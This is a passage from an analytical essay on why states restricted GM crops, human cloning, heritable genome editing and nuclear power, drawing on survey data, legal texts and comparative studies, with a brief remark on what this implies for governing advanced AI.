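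People opposed GM crops for many reasons, including corporate power and the future of farming. Seifert argues that trade law and EU law accepted only physical harm to health or the environment as grounds for a restriction, so every dispute became one about scientific evidence of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) allowed states to ban cultivation for reasons beyond safety, such as land use, social and economic effects, or public policy. Governments could also take a simpler route and ask the company to exclude their territory, and the exclusion took effect unless the company objected within 30 days.

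Governments had until 3 October 2015 to ask for their territory to be excluded from the cultivation of MON 810. *15 EU nations opt to stay GMO-free* (2015), an AFP report from two days before the deadline, counted requests from 15 of the 28 members. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016) gives the final number as 19. Seventeen of the requests covered a whole country, Belgium's covered only Wallonia, and the United Kingdom's left out England. Monsanto did not object to any of them.

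The directive's drafters also hoped that governments able to opt out would stop obstructing approvals for other countries. That has not happened. MON 810, first authorised in 1998, is still the only GM crop that farmers may grow in the EU, according to *National prohibitions*, a page from BVL, the German federal office responsible for GM crops.

### What set the 19 apart

Whether a country's farmers already grew GM maize predicts fairly well whether it later asked to be excluded. Around 2013, six EU members grew it: Spain, Portugal, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Romania and Poland. Of these, only Poland asked to be excluded, compared with 18 of the other 22 members. This fits the idea that an established group of users makes a restriction harder to adopt. But some of the causation runs the other way. France and Germany grew no GM maize because they had already banned it.

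Public opinion is a less reliable guide. Sweden was the most worried country in the 1995 survey, yet it did not ask for an exclusion. A ban may have seemed pointless because Swedish farmers grow little maize, but Malta also grows very little and did ask for an exclusion. The party in power explains little in the two largest countries. A left-wing French government joined the moratorium in 1999, a right-wing one banned MON 810 in 2008, and a conservative minister banned it in Germany in 2009.

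National policies did not converge between 2011 and 2015 by the usual measure, a fall in the standard deviation, even though the number of states restricting MON 810 rose to 19. If a state scores 1 for restricting the crop and 0 otherwise, the mean in 2011 was 0.22 and the standard deviation was 0.42, with 6 of 27 members restricting it (counting only safeguard bans). In 2015, 19 of 28 members did, and the mean was 0.68 and the standard deviation 0.47. Policy had become much stricter on average, but members were slightly more divided, because the minority without restrictions in 2015 was larger than the minority with bans in 2011.

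### How far governments acted on their own

Five governments declared the moratorium together, and it also applied to countries that had not asked for it. For Spain or Britain, it was closer to harmonization than to a response to voters at home. The bans and opt-outs are better examples of parallel restriction, since EU law permitted them without requiring them.

Domestic pressure came first in several countries. France reversed its position after the protests of 1996–98. Bulgaria announced a five-year moratorium in 2010 and made it a permanent ban after large demonstrations. The 1990 directive and the early Danish and Austrian objections are harder to attribute to backlash, because they came before the soy shipments that set off the mass campaigns. But the directive gave governments a legal way to act when the public later became angry.

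Of the 2015 requests, Latvia's and Greece's came in July and the other 17 between 15 September and 2 October. The deadline explains this rush more simply than copying does, and most of the governments with safeguard bans had made up their minds years before. Copying is more plausible among the campaigners. *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* describes a coalition of groups that worked across borders and linked the risks of GM crops to demands for openness and public participation. National publics may therefore have been reacting to a shared campaign as well as to a common shock, the food scares of the 1990s. Austria and France would probably have restricted GM crops even if no other state had, but this is much less certain for Malta and Cyprus.

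Most countries without public anger over genetically modified crops, most notably the United States, did not restrict them. This supports the view that backlash led to the restrictions, although Sweden had no ban despite public worry.

### Restrictions that spread to Africa

Outside Europe, some governments restricted GM crops even though their own voters had not demanded it. In 2002 several southern African states objected to American food aid because it contained GM maize, and Zambia refused it altogether during a food shortage. Bernauer reports that many developing countries turned down help with GM technology because they feared losing agricultural exports to markets that rejected GM crops. Seifert expected the same pressure to move exporters closer to European-style rules the more they depended on European buyers.

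If that fear was the cause, the restrictions were a case of regulatory competition making rules stricter. However, the political scientist Robert Paarlberg found that the exports at risk were small. Many of Africa's main exports to Europe, such as coffee and cocoa, had no GM version on the market. Governments may have overestimated the danger. Exporters may also have worried that buyers would avoid everything from a country known to grow GM crops.

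Europe's influence was not limited to trade. According to Bernauer, EU countries and non-governmental organisations were highly reluctant to include biotechnology in their aid programmes. The United States pushed in the opposite direction, and both sides tried to "entice, coerce, or cajole" undecided governments. Because of this outside pressure, African restrictions are weak evidence that similar domestic pressures lead states to similar laws. They do show that a backlash in rich importing countries can affect policy in countries that have not had one.

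### What the restrictions did not stop

European governments banned the cultivation of GM crops much more readily than their use as animal feed. The 2015 directive covers only cultivation and leaves imports under common EU rules. By 2012 the EU had authorised 48 GM organisms, mostly for use in animal feed, food or food additives, and was importing about 30 million tonnes of GM crops a year to feed animals. Farmers needed the protein, and shoppers had little sign of its use because EU law does not require a label on meat or milk from animals that ate GM feed. This is a clear case of leakage, since Europe stopped most GM cultivation at home but imported GM crops grown abroad.

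Even within the EU, cultivation never stopped completely. Spain planted 137,000 hectares of GM maize in 2013, about a fifth of its maize crop.

European and American policies on biotechnology were similar in the mid-1980s, but by 2003 Bernauer was describing "regulatory polarization", with Argentina and Canada on the American side, Norway and Switzerland on the European side, and many countries in between. Farmers worldwide planted about 58 million hectares of GM crops in 2002 and were planting roughly 200 million a year by the early 2020s. Brazil, which Bernauer had placed in the middle group, became the second-largest grower after the United States.

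Europe's refusal slowed some products. Bernauer attributes much of the delay in bringing GM wheat and rice to market to polarization, since companies could not be sure that anyone would buy the harvest. McDonald's and Frito-Lay also stopped buying GM ingredients in the United States, where the law still allowed them. European buyers could influence which crops were worth developing, but Europe was not a pivotal state, because soybeans, maize and cotton had large enough markets without it.

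### Gene editing and the first rollback

Comparable surveys show hardly any change in European concern about GM food between 2019, when 27% of people picked it as one of the risks that concerned them most, and 2022, when 26% did. The 2019 figure is often compared with 69% in 2010, but the 2010 survey asked people to rate how worried they were about each risk on a list, which gives higher numbers for almost any subject. Only 8% picked genome editing in 2022, which suggests that hostility to GM food has not extended to the newer technique.

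Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen point, usually without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the existing GM law. The ruling would have been hard to enforce because standard tests generally cannot tell small edits, which switch off or slightly alter a gene, from natural mutations. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that 92% of the applications in a European database involve such edits.

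Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, adopted on 17 June 2026, relaxes the rules from 17 July 2028. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that it divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and most GM rules no longer apply to them. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes, which remain under GM law, and states may still ban their cultivation. Category 1 excludes herbicide tolerance and insecticide production, the traits of the crops that caused the uproar in 1996.

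The April 2026 vote shows how far national governments' positions had moved since 2015. The table combines the 2015 requests with the votes in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2026). It omits the United Kingdom, which has since left the EU.

| Position on MON 810 in 2015 | For the 2026 regulation | Abstained | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for exclusion (18 states) | 11 | Belgium, Bulgaria, Germany | Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Slovenia |
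| Did not ask (9 states) | 7 | None | Romania, Slovakia |

Eleven countries that had excluded MON 810, including France, Italy and Poland, thus voted to loosen the rules on gene editing. Approval required states representing 65% of the EU's population, and the 18 in favour represented 66.59%, according to Inf'OGM, a French outlet critical of GM crops. The loss of one medium-sized country would have blocked the regulation.

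Competition seems to have mattered more to the rollback than any collapse in public concern. The European Commission presented the new rules as support for innovation and competitiveness, and Regnault-Roger and colleagues note that many other countries had already simplified theirs. The rollback is partial, because it leaves the bans on older GM crops in place.

The regulation takes away some of the freedom that states gained in 2015. Croatia and Hungary voted against it partly because it does not let each government ban category 1 plants on its own territory, as they wanted for all edited plants. In 1999 five governments could keep GM crops out of countries that wanted them, but from 2028 even countries that voted against the new rules will have to let their farmers grow category 1 plants.

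## Moral objection at low cost: bans on human cloning

States gave up even less by banning the cloning of human beings than Europeans did by rejecting GM crops, since nobody had cloned a person and few people wanted to. Many countries passed such bans after 1997, while the United Nations (UN) failed to agree on a treaty. The same countries disagreed over whether to let scientists clone human embryos for medical research, which promised more benefit.

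### One technique, two uses

To clone a mammal, scientists usually take the nucleus of a body cell, which contains its DNA, and put it into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed. An electric pulse helps the two fuse. If all goes well, the egg becomes an embryo with nearly the same DNA as the donor (Dushyanthen, 2026, *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born*).

In reproductive cloning, a doctor would implant a cloned embryo in a woman's womb so that she could give birth to a child. In research cloning, often called therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it. They hoped to use these cells to grow tissue that matched the patient. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) reports that people who believe human life begins at fertilisation consider research cloning reproductive too, because it also creates a human being.

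Dolly the sheep, the first cloned mammal, was born in July 1996, and *Nature* reported it in February 1997. The news was a shock common to all countries, because it made human cloning look possible everywhere at once. The American president soon called human cloning "morally unacceptable", and Britain's fertility regulator said it would not license the technique as a treatment, as *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning* recounts. Research cloning became a serious prospect only in 1998, when scientists announced they had extracted stem cells from human embryos.

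Some bans on human cloning predate Dolly the sheep. The Australian state of Victoria outlawed it in 1984, after a commission raised concerns about in vitro fertilisation (IVF), according to Relias Media's *Twinning/cloning laws are more regulated elsewhere*. Spain had a ban by 1988, Germany by 1990, Sweden by 1991, Austria by 1992 and Iceland by May 1996. These laws did not come out of any public debate about cloning, as Pattinson and Caulfield (2004) point out in *Variations and voids*, so a backlash against cloning cannot explain them.

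Several of the older laws also did not clearly cover cloning, because they protected fertilised eggs and cloning involves no fertilisation. In Britain the Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed cloning, went to court to argue that the country's 1990 law did not cover it, presumably hoping that Parliament would pass something stricter. Parliament passed a separate ban on reproductive cloning in 2001. The House of Lords, then the highest court, later ruled that the 1990 law had covered cloned embryos.

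### How many states have a ban

Pattinson and Caulfield surveyed the thirty countries for which they could find reliable information in 2004. They read the laws or translations where they could, and otherwise relied on published accounts and personal contacts. None of the thirty permitted reproductive cloning. Twenty-three had national legislation against it, though the bans in Israel, New Zealand and Russia were temporary. China banned it through ministerial regulations and India through guidelines. Luxembourg and Thailand had no rule on it.

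*Stem Cell Statute in Jordan* cites a larger survey of 50 countries, all of which prohibited reproductive cloning, 45 by law and five by guideline. *Human Cloning Policies*, published by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns for limits on genetic technologies, counts about 46 countries with formal bans, less than a quarter of all countries. Countries that have a policy therefore agree, but most countries may have none. Many of those without one are developing countries, and delegates to later UN talks attributed this partly to a lack of bioethics institutions. The absence of a ban is therefore poor evidence that a country's public was unconcerned about cloning.

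The most important gap is in the United States. Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills after Dolly, but none became law, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. The Pew Charitable Trusts noted in 2005 that some bills would have banned both kinds of cloning and others only the reproductive kind. Supporters of both versions opposed cloned babies, but neither side seems to have been willing to accept the other's version.

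American states filled part of the gap. According to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning*, by 2015 seven states had banned cloning for both reproduction and research, and ten, including California and Massachusetts, had banned it for reproduction but allowed it for research. Minnesota's law appeared to do the reverse, forbidding cloning for research without mentioning cloning to produce babies.

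### Whether states led or followed

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 45 member states in 2004 and 47 by 2017, produced the first binding international text on human cloning. This 1998 protocol to its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine prohibits any attempt to create a person genetically identical to another, living or dead. The table lists the 23 national laws in Pattinson and Caulfield's survey alongside the international texts.

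| Period | International activity | National laws |
|---|---|---|
| Before Dolly's announcement | None on cloning | Spain, Germany, Sweden, Austria, Iceland |
| Rest of 1997 | Non-binding texts from UNESCO and the World Health Organization | Denmark, Mexico, Peru |
| 1998–2000 | Council of Europe protocol | Switzerland, Finland, Israel |
| 2001–2004 | UN treaty talks | United Kingdom, Australia, Greece, Netherlands, New Zealand, Russia, Belgium, Italy, South Korea, Norway, Canada, France |

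Some states acted slightly earlier than the table shows. France's 2004 law replaced one passed before Dolly, and the United Kingdom's 1990 law already banned one form of cloning.

The protocol binds only countries that ratify it, although the timing of the laws suggests that states followed an international lead, since fifteen of the 23 date from the year of the protocol or later. Langlois reports that 23 of the Council's 47 members had ratified it by 2017. In 2004 only three of the thirty surveyed countries had ratified both the convention and the protocol. One of the three was Portugal, which had no law of its own, so its ban is a case of harmonization. Britain had not signed the convention. Israel, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Canada, all outside Europe, passed bans although no treaty obliged them to.

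The UN took up cloning after individual states had. France and Germany asked it in 2001 to negotiate a binding ban on reproductive cloning, and the talks lasted four years. Some governments feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would imply approval of research cloning. Others wanted to pursue research cloning and could not accept a ban on both. Lorenzi's *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* reported that a network of 63 science academies urged the UN to prohibit only reproductive cloning. The first group of governments would not accept such a limited ban.

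On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The declaration is not binding, and a diplomat quoted in The Scientist's *UN bans reproductive cloning* said the text was deliberately ambiguous. Fourteen European governments voted for it and 17 against, according to *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms* by C-Fam, a group that supported the declaration. None of the surveyed countries allowed the cloning of babies, so a vote against the declaration did not mean support for it.

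By the time of the vote, most countries that wanted a ban and could pass one had probably done so. UNESCO had already counted 21 countries with explicit bans and eight that interpreted their existing laws as prohibiting cloning, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban*.

UNESCO tried again from 2008. Its working group recommended a convention, dropped the idea a year later and then returned to it. Germany, which had helped to start the UN talks, called a convention premature, and so did Brazil. An expert on the committee asked why a convention had been timely in 2001 but no longer was. UNESCO gave up in 2011. By 2015 its member states were more favourable to a ban, but Langlois found no practical progress.

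International talks may still have encouraged national laws by keeping attention on cloning. Twelve of the 23 laws date from the years of the UN negotiations. But in those years a religious sect and an Italian doctor also announced attempts to clone a human being, which could have had the same effect. The legal scholar Greely (2020) writes in *'A real mystery'* that the bans generally came before these announcements. The table only partly supports this, since about half its laws date from 2001 or later.

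Countries copying one another probably affected the timing and form of some laws, although no two countries in Pattinson and Caulfield's survey had identical rules. There is less evidence of domestic pressure than for GM crops. According to *What counts as an embryo?*, South Korea passed its law after a public debate that Dolly had started. But governments seem to have acted mostly because almost everyone disapproved of reproductive cloning, not because voters threatened to punish them.

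### Agreement about babies, disagreement about embryos

In 2004, 26 of the 30 countries had a ban on reproductive cloning, counting China's and India's official rules and Portugal's ratification. The standard deviation was 0.34, using the same scoring as for the GM crop bans. Seventeen countries did not permit research cloning, and up to 13 may have. The standard deviation there was 0.50, the highest possible for a yes-or-no score.

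In the payoff model, a ban on reproductive cloning had almost no direct cost and no competitive loss, so even a small political gain was enough to justify one. Banning research cloning meant giving up possible treatments and perhaps an industry. Britain, which had the largest biotechnology industry in Europe, allowed research cloning under licence. Belgium also passed a law permitting it, China allowed it by regulation, and South Korea was preparing to approve limited research.

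Economic interest explains only part of the split. Finland, Greece, Israel, Russia and Sweden appeared to allow research cloning only because of possible gaps in their laws, though Greece's gap looks intentional. Germany and Switzerland banned it despite having large drug companies. Among American states, California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which had biotechnology firms to protect, permitted the research, but Montana and Iowa permitted it too. Views on the moral status of the embryo also divided the states, often along the same lines as economic interest. Pattinson and Caulfield thought the countries were too similar for culture alone to explain such different laws.

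Bans on research cloning are the harder test of moral objection because the research promised a benefit. A narrow majority of the countries surveyed banned it anyway. Scientific American's *A Patchwork of Laws* asked whether those countries would let their patients have treatments developed elsewhere. If they would, they gave up less than it appeared, because their patients could still benefit from research done in other countries.

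That choice never arose on a large scale. Scientists found a way to turn ordinary adult cells into stem cells without making an embryo, and Greely notes that this cast doubt on the value of research cloning. The new technology made the disagreement less important, though neither side had won.

### Did the bans work?

The bans may not be why no one is known to have cloned a human being. Many countries never banned reproductive cloning, and nobody has announced an attempt there in recent years either. Researchers had shown by 2013 that they could clone human embryos, so basic feasibility alone doesn't explain the lack of attempts since then, which Greely calls "a real mystery".

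Countries gave up little by banning human cloning, partly because it is risky and demand is low. Cloning animals still fails often and is expensive, and Langlois found that people on both sides of the ethical debate mostly agreed that trying it on humans would be unsafe. People who want a genetically related child usually have other ways to have one. Cloning has become a business where it has customers, as it does among pet owners. In 2026, IFLScience's *So You've Decided To Clone Your Pet For $50,000* discussed whether owners should buy copies of their animals.

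Sceptics argue that the bans held because cloning was dangerous and hardly anyone wanted it. That explains the outcome well, but it doesn't explain the form of the laws as well. A government worried only about safety could have chosen a moratorium and reviewed it when the technique improved, as Israel did with its five-year limit, but most countries chose permanent bans. The sceptics' argument also doesn't explain why so many countries banned research cloning, which created no child who could be harmed.

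Advanced AI has more in common with research cloning than with reproductive cloning, because it offers medical benefits and profit, and firms can work on it in other countries. Moral disapproval did not produce general agreement on research cloning, even though its benefits were still speculative.

### Editing the genes of future children

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. Doctors already use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to treat patients with sickle cell disease, but those changes are not inherited. As with cloning, scientists can edit embryos in the laboratory without starting a pregnancy.

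Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, looked for relevant policies in 106 countries and found them in 96, counting guidelines, codes and treaties as well as laws. *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, a statement from the Center for Genetics and Society, gives further detail. The Center opposes heritable genome editing and employed two of the researchers.

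| Policy | Edited embryos for pregnancy | Edited embryos for laboratory research |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 75 (5 with exceptions) | 23 (4 with exceptions) |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| No policy or unclear | 21 | 62 |

Heritable genome editing follows the same pattern as cloning, with near agreement on making children and disagreement over research, though most states had no policy on editing research at all. More of the agreement comes from a treaty than it did for cloning. *Editing the Human Genome* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) reports that most European Union members have ratified the convention that the cloning protocol supplements, and that this convention bans heritable editing. Germany, Canada and Australia have their own statutes. Some bans came long before CRISPR. Israel's 1999 cloning law, for example, also covered permanent genetic changes to reproductive cells, at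 a time when the country lost nothing by giving them up.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and China changed its law (Foong 2025, *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*). China thus tightened its rules in response to a domestic scandal, though condemnation also came from abroad. He Jiankui has since left prison and returned to gene-editing research without government support.

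The United States restricts gene-edited babies more firmly than cloned ones. For about a decade, Congress has attached a clause to its annual spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. This in effect makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). The clause may have passed where the cloning bills failed because it leaves open what privately funded laboratories may do. But Congress must renew it every year, so it could lapse without a vote to repeal it.

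Privately funded research has continued. In June 2026 a Columbia University team reported editing single-cell human embryos with a method that avoids cutting both strands of the DNA. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for IVF patients, supported the work. The team called clinical use premature, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*.

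Companies have begun to test the bans on gene-edited babies in a way they never tested those on cloning. Of three American start-ups that drew attention in 2025, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio have closed, citing money problems and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The third, Preventive, has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. A founder of another company, Nucleostream, suggested implanting edited embryos abroad and thought one to two years might be enough. Manhattan's co-founder has since started Origin Genomics, which said it would work only in the United States. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported that Origin hopes to prove that the benefits of editing out disease-causing genes outweigh the risks.

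Medical demand for embryo editing is small for now. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their IVF embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve parents who would pass a disorder to every embryo. Thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa may be in that position because of sickle cell disease. The larger market would be parents who want taller or cleverer children, but scientists doubt that editing could do much for traits that depend on many genes.

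Much of the industry supports the restriction. In 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global ban on heritable gene editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. Their members mostly treat existing patients, so they have little to gain from edited babies, and another scandal could hurt them. The Broad Institute, which licenses important editing tools, also forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes.

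Public opinion is less hostile to gene editing than the laws suggest. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 of them also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. If editing became safe, governments might face pressure both to allow it and to keep it banned.

South Africa has come closest to departing from other countries' restrictions. In 2024, its research ethics council issued guidelines that created a path for research on heritable editing and anticipated eventual clinical use. Critics objected to the prospect of children with edited genes, and the council had consulted only other ethics committees. South Africa repealed the guidelines in 2025, according to *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*. No treaty required the repeal, and domestic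 pressure seems to have been enough while the country had no safe treatment to give up.

*Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021) predicts that national policies will diverge if heritable editing proves safe and effective. Policies have already diverged on three-person IVF, which uses a donor's egg to stop a mother passing on certain diseases. The United States prohibits it, but clinics in countries without rules now routinely sell it to foreign patients, according to Emma McDonald Kennedy's summary of a 2026 investigation by the news outlet STAT.

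## Accidents as a common shock: nuclear phase-outs

Several states decided to close their nuclear plants after reactor accidents, though no treaty required them to. A state that does this loses electricity it already uses and may have to write off billions in construction costs, whereas states that banned human cloning gave up something nobody was doing. Other states kept building nuclear plants after the same accidents. The accidents explain the timing of many governments' decisions to close plants, but they are much less useful for explaining which governments made that decision.

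### Ten states and three accidents

On 28 March 1979, part of the fuel in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and melted. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the fire released radioactive material over Europe for about nine days. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) gives Three Mile Island a rating of 5 on the international seven-point scale and the other two a rating of 7. After Chernobyl, states promised to notify each other of accidents that could affect their neighbours, but they made no commitment to close reactors.

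| State | Decision | Trigger at home | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Voters rejected a finished plant in November 1978, and parliament banned nuclear power in December | The government called a referendum it expected to win | Ban in force |
| United States | No national ban, but stricter safety rules after 1979 | An accident at home, on top of protests and lawsuits | More than 90 reactors, the most of any country |
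| Sweden | Referendum in March 1980, after which parliament set 2010 as the end date | Parties split over nuclear power, with an election due in 1979 | Six reactors; parliament dropped the phase-out in 2010 |
| Italy | Referendums in November 1987 and June 2011 | Opponents' petitions forced both votes | No reactors; the government wants to allow new ones |
| Germany | Laws of 2002 and 2011 | Greens in government, then a state election just after Fukushima | No reactors since April 2023 |
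| Switzerland | Ten-year moratorium in 1990; vote to ban new reactors in 2017 | Citizens can force national referendums | Four reactors; the government proposed in 2025 to lift the ban |
| Belgium | Law of 2003 | Green parties in the governing coalition | Two reactors; parliament repealed the law in 2025 |
| Taiwan | Law of 2017 to end nuclear power by 2025 | Mass protests, then an anti-nuclear party's election victory in 2016 | None running since May 2025; restart under study |
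| France | Law of 2015 to cut nuclear power's share of electricity from 75% to 50% by 2025 | The Socialists' election pact with the Greens | 57 reactors; parliament dropped the target in 2023 |
| China | Halt to new approvals from March 2011 to October 2012 | A government safety review, with no election to fear | The world's largest construction programme |

Austria acted before any of the three accidents. According to Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, 50.47% voted against opening the plant at Zwentendorf. The governing Social Democrats had expected to win, and probably would have if most leaders of the conservative opposition had not urged a "No" vote, although their party officially took no side.

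Sweden's referendum seems to have been a direct response to Three Mile Island, but it restricted nuclear power less than its reputation suggests. The most popular option let utilities expand to 12 reactors, twice as many as were then running, and close them later. Arne Kaijser calls it "The Referendum that Preserved Nuclear Power" in *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*.

The ten states as a group moved towards restriction but did not become more alike. One state had a closing date or a ban on new reactors at the start of 1979, and six did at the start of 2018. If a state with either restriction counts as 1 and any other state as 0, the mean rose from 0.1 to 0.6 and the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.49. These states are not a random sample, and a larger sample would include many countries that never considered nuclear power.

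### Chernobyl in four neighbouring countries

Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* uses newspaper reports to count anti-nuclear protests in West Germany, Switzerland, France and the Netherlands. After Chernobyl, protests multiplied in Germany, and Switzerland had a few mass demonstrations. France had slightly more protests than before but no significant rise in participation, and the Netherlands had no increase. At one bridge over the Rhine, German authorities told children not to play on the grass, while French authorities on the other side declared lettuces harmless that were very similar to those in Germany.

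When the Chernobyl accident happened, German campaigners were already fighting a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month earlier. The Social Democrats, the main opposition party, had opposed the plant since 1984. In France, all the major parties supported nuclear power and the anti-nuclear movement had shrunk to almost nothing.

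Koopmans and Duyvendak may go too far in concluding that the severity of a problem explains little about the protest that follows. Germany and Switzerland had higher average radiation doses than France and the Netherlands, and they also had more protest. Koopmans and Duyvendak reply that nobody could have known the averages in the first weeks, and that radiation in some parts of France measured up to 400 times the normal level. But *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that Swedish municipalities with more fallout voted more heavily for the Green Party, after adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power.

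The Dutch government was about to choose a site for two new nuclear plants when the Chernobyl accident happened, shortly before a national election. It quickly postponed the decision, though there was almost no protest, and only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed. Public opinion still played a part, which someone looking for a large protest before the policy change would miss.

Public opinion did not converge either. According to an analysis of European surveys published by the LSE, opposition to nuclear energy rose after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and then slowly declined over twenty years. Countries differed more during those years than before 1986, because attitudes returned to their old level in only some of them.

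### Institutions, allies and money already spent

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt offered an influential explanation for such differences in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). He compared anti-nuclear movements in four democracies and asked how easily each could get a hearing and how well each state could carry out its policies. A state is more open to new demands when it has more parties and a more independent legislature. It is better at carrying out policy when its administration is centralised, the government has more control over the economy, and the courts defer to the government. The table gives Kitschelt's expectations, as summarised in Honda's *Political Process Approach* (1997).

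| | Strong at carrying out policy | Weak at carrying out policy |
|---|---|---|
| Open to new demands | Sweden: movements work within the system and win reforms | United States: movements get a hearing but win few reforms |
| Closed to new demands | France: movements confront the state and win little | West Germany: movements confront the state and win few reforms |

In a weak state, opponents who cannot change national energy policy may still delay or block a plant's construction through courts or local authorities. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes how German campaigners used a nuclear waste law to do this.

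Honda reports the common criticism that Kitschelt's scheme is too static. Between 2002 and 2011, Germany adopted a phase-out, postponed it and then brought it forward, while its institutions stayed much the same. The scheme also leaves out what governments and established parties do for reasons of their own.

Kolb, who worked for a German foundation that supports protest movements, tested a wider set of explanations on 18 industrialised democracies in the years before Chernobyl. For each country, he calculated the share of reactors planned, under construction or in operation that it cancelled or closed. He then checked whether countries that ranked high on this measure also ranked high on each of eight possible causes, such as the strength of the anti-nuclear movement or public hostility to nuclear power.

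| Possible cause | All 18 countries | 14 countries with nuclear programmes under way |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict among political leaders | Clear link | Clear link, the strongest |
| Public hostility | Clear link | Weaker link |
| Open political institutions | No clear link | Clear link |
| Small population | Clear link | No clear link |
| Strength of the movement | No clear link | No clear link |
| Swings in voters' party choices | No clear link | No clear link |
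| Dependence on imported energy | No clear link | No clear link |

The eighth factor was whether the country had a nuclear programme to abandon. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway did not, and their anti-nuclear movements succeeded completely even though they were only moderately strong. Kolb argues that this was because these governments had spent little and wanted to avoid a conflict. Once a state had invested heavily, its leaders were more committed, and opponents needed open political institutions to obstruct construction. France had one of Europe's strongest movements, but its political leaders were united and its institutions were closed, so the movement had almost no way to influence policy.

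As Kolb acknowledges, eighteen countries are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. Leaders were often divided in the same countries where the public was hostile. His measure also seems to count every planned reactor that a country never built, including those that utilities dropped because they no longer needed the electricity. He may therefore be crediting protesters with some cancellations that would have happened anyway.

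Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, a study of 12 democracies. They suggest, as a hypothesis for further research, that policy is more likely to change when intense protest agrees with public opinion and has major political allies. Japan's experience fits this hypothesis. Japan had large anti-nuclear protests after Fukushima, but *A New Wave Against the Rock* notes that they had no direct effect on elections. The party most closely associated with nuclear power returned to government in December 2012.

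A government also has to replace the electricity. Germany had coal. It kept its coal subsidies and added new coal plants after legislating its first phase-out in 2002 (Jewell 2017). Japan, which had to import most of its fuel, was planning many more reactors at the time. Ukraine had more reason than any other country to reject nuclear power, but it kept its reactors after independence because it badly needed the energy. By 2016 they supplied more than half of its electricity, according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*.

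Suppliers of substitutes have political interests too. In *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, Qian (2023) found that nuclear construction in democracies slowed more where fossil fuel reserves were large. These reserves could have made it cheaper to restrict nuclear power, or coal and gas producers could have lobbied for restrictions. Makarin and colleagues present evidence of lobbying. After Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, and British MPs sponsored by mining unions spoke against it more often. A backlash may therefore produce the strongest restrictions when they also benefit an established industry.

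State ownership is harder to assess. France's state-owned utility could borrow cheaply and build to a national plan, while a private American utility had to satisfy investors at every delay. But Kolb notes that earlier comparative research found no clear effect of state involvement in the electricity industry. State ownership probably protects nuclear power only while the government wants it.

### Germany: two phase-outs and an extension

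According to Big Think, Germany built its last nuclear plant in 1989, so the later argument was about how long the existing plants would run. The Greens entered the federal government with the Social Democrats in 1998, thirty years after the first nuclear protests. In June 2000 the government and the utilities agreed on a phase-out, which parliament made law in 2002. Each plant received a quota of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of about 32 years, so the last plant would have closed in about 2022.

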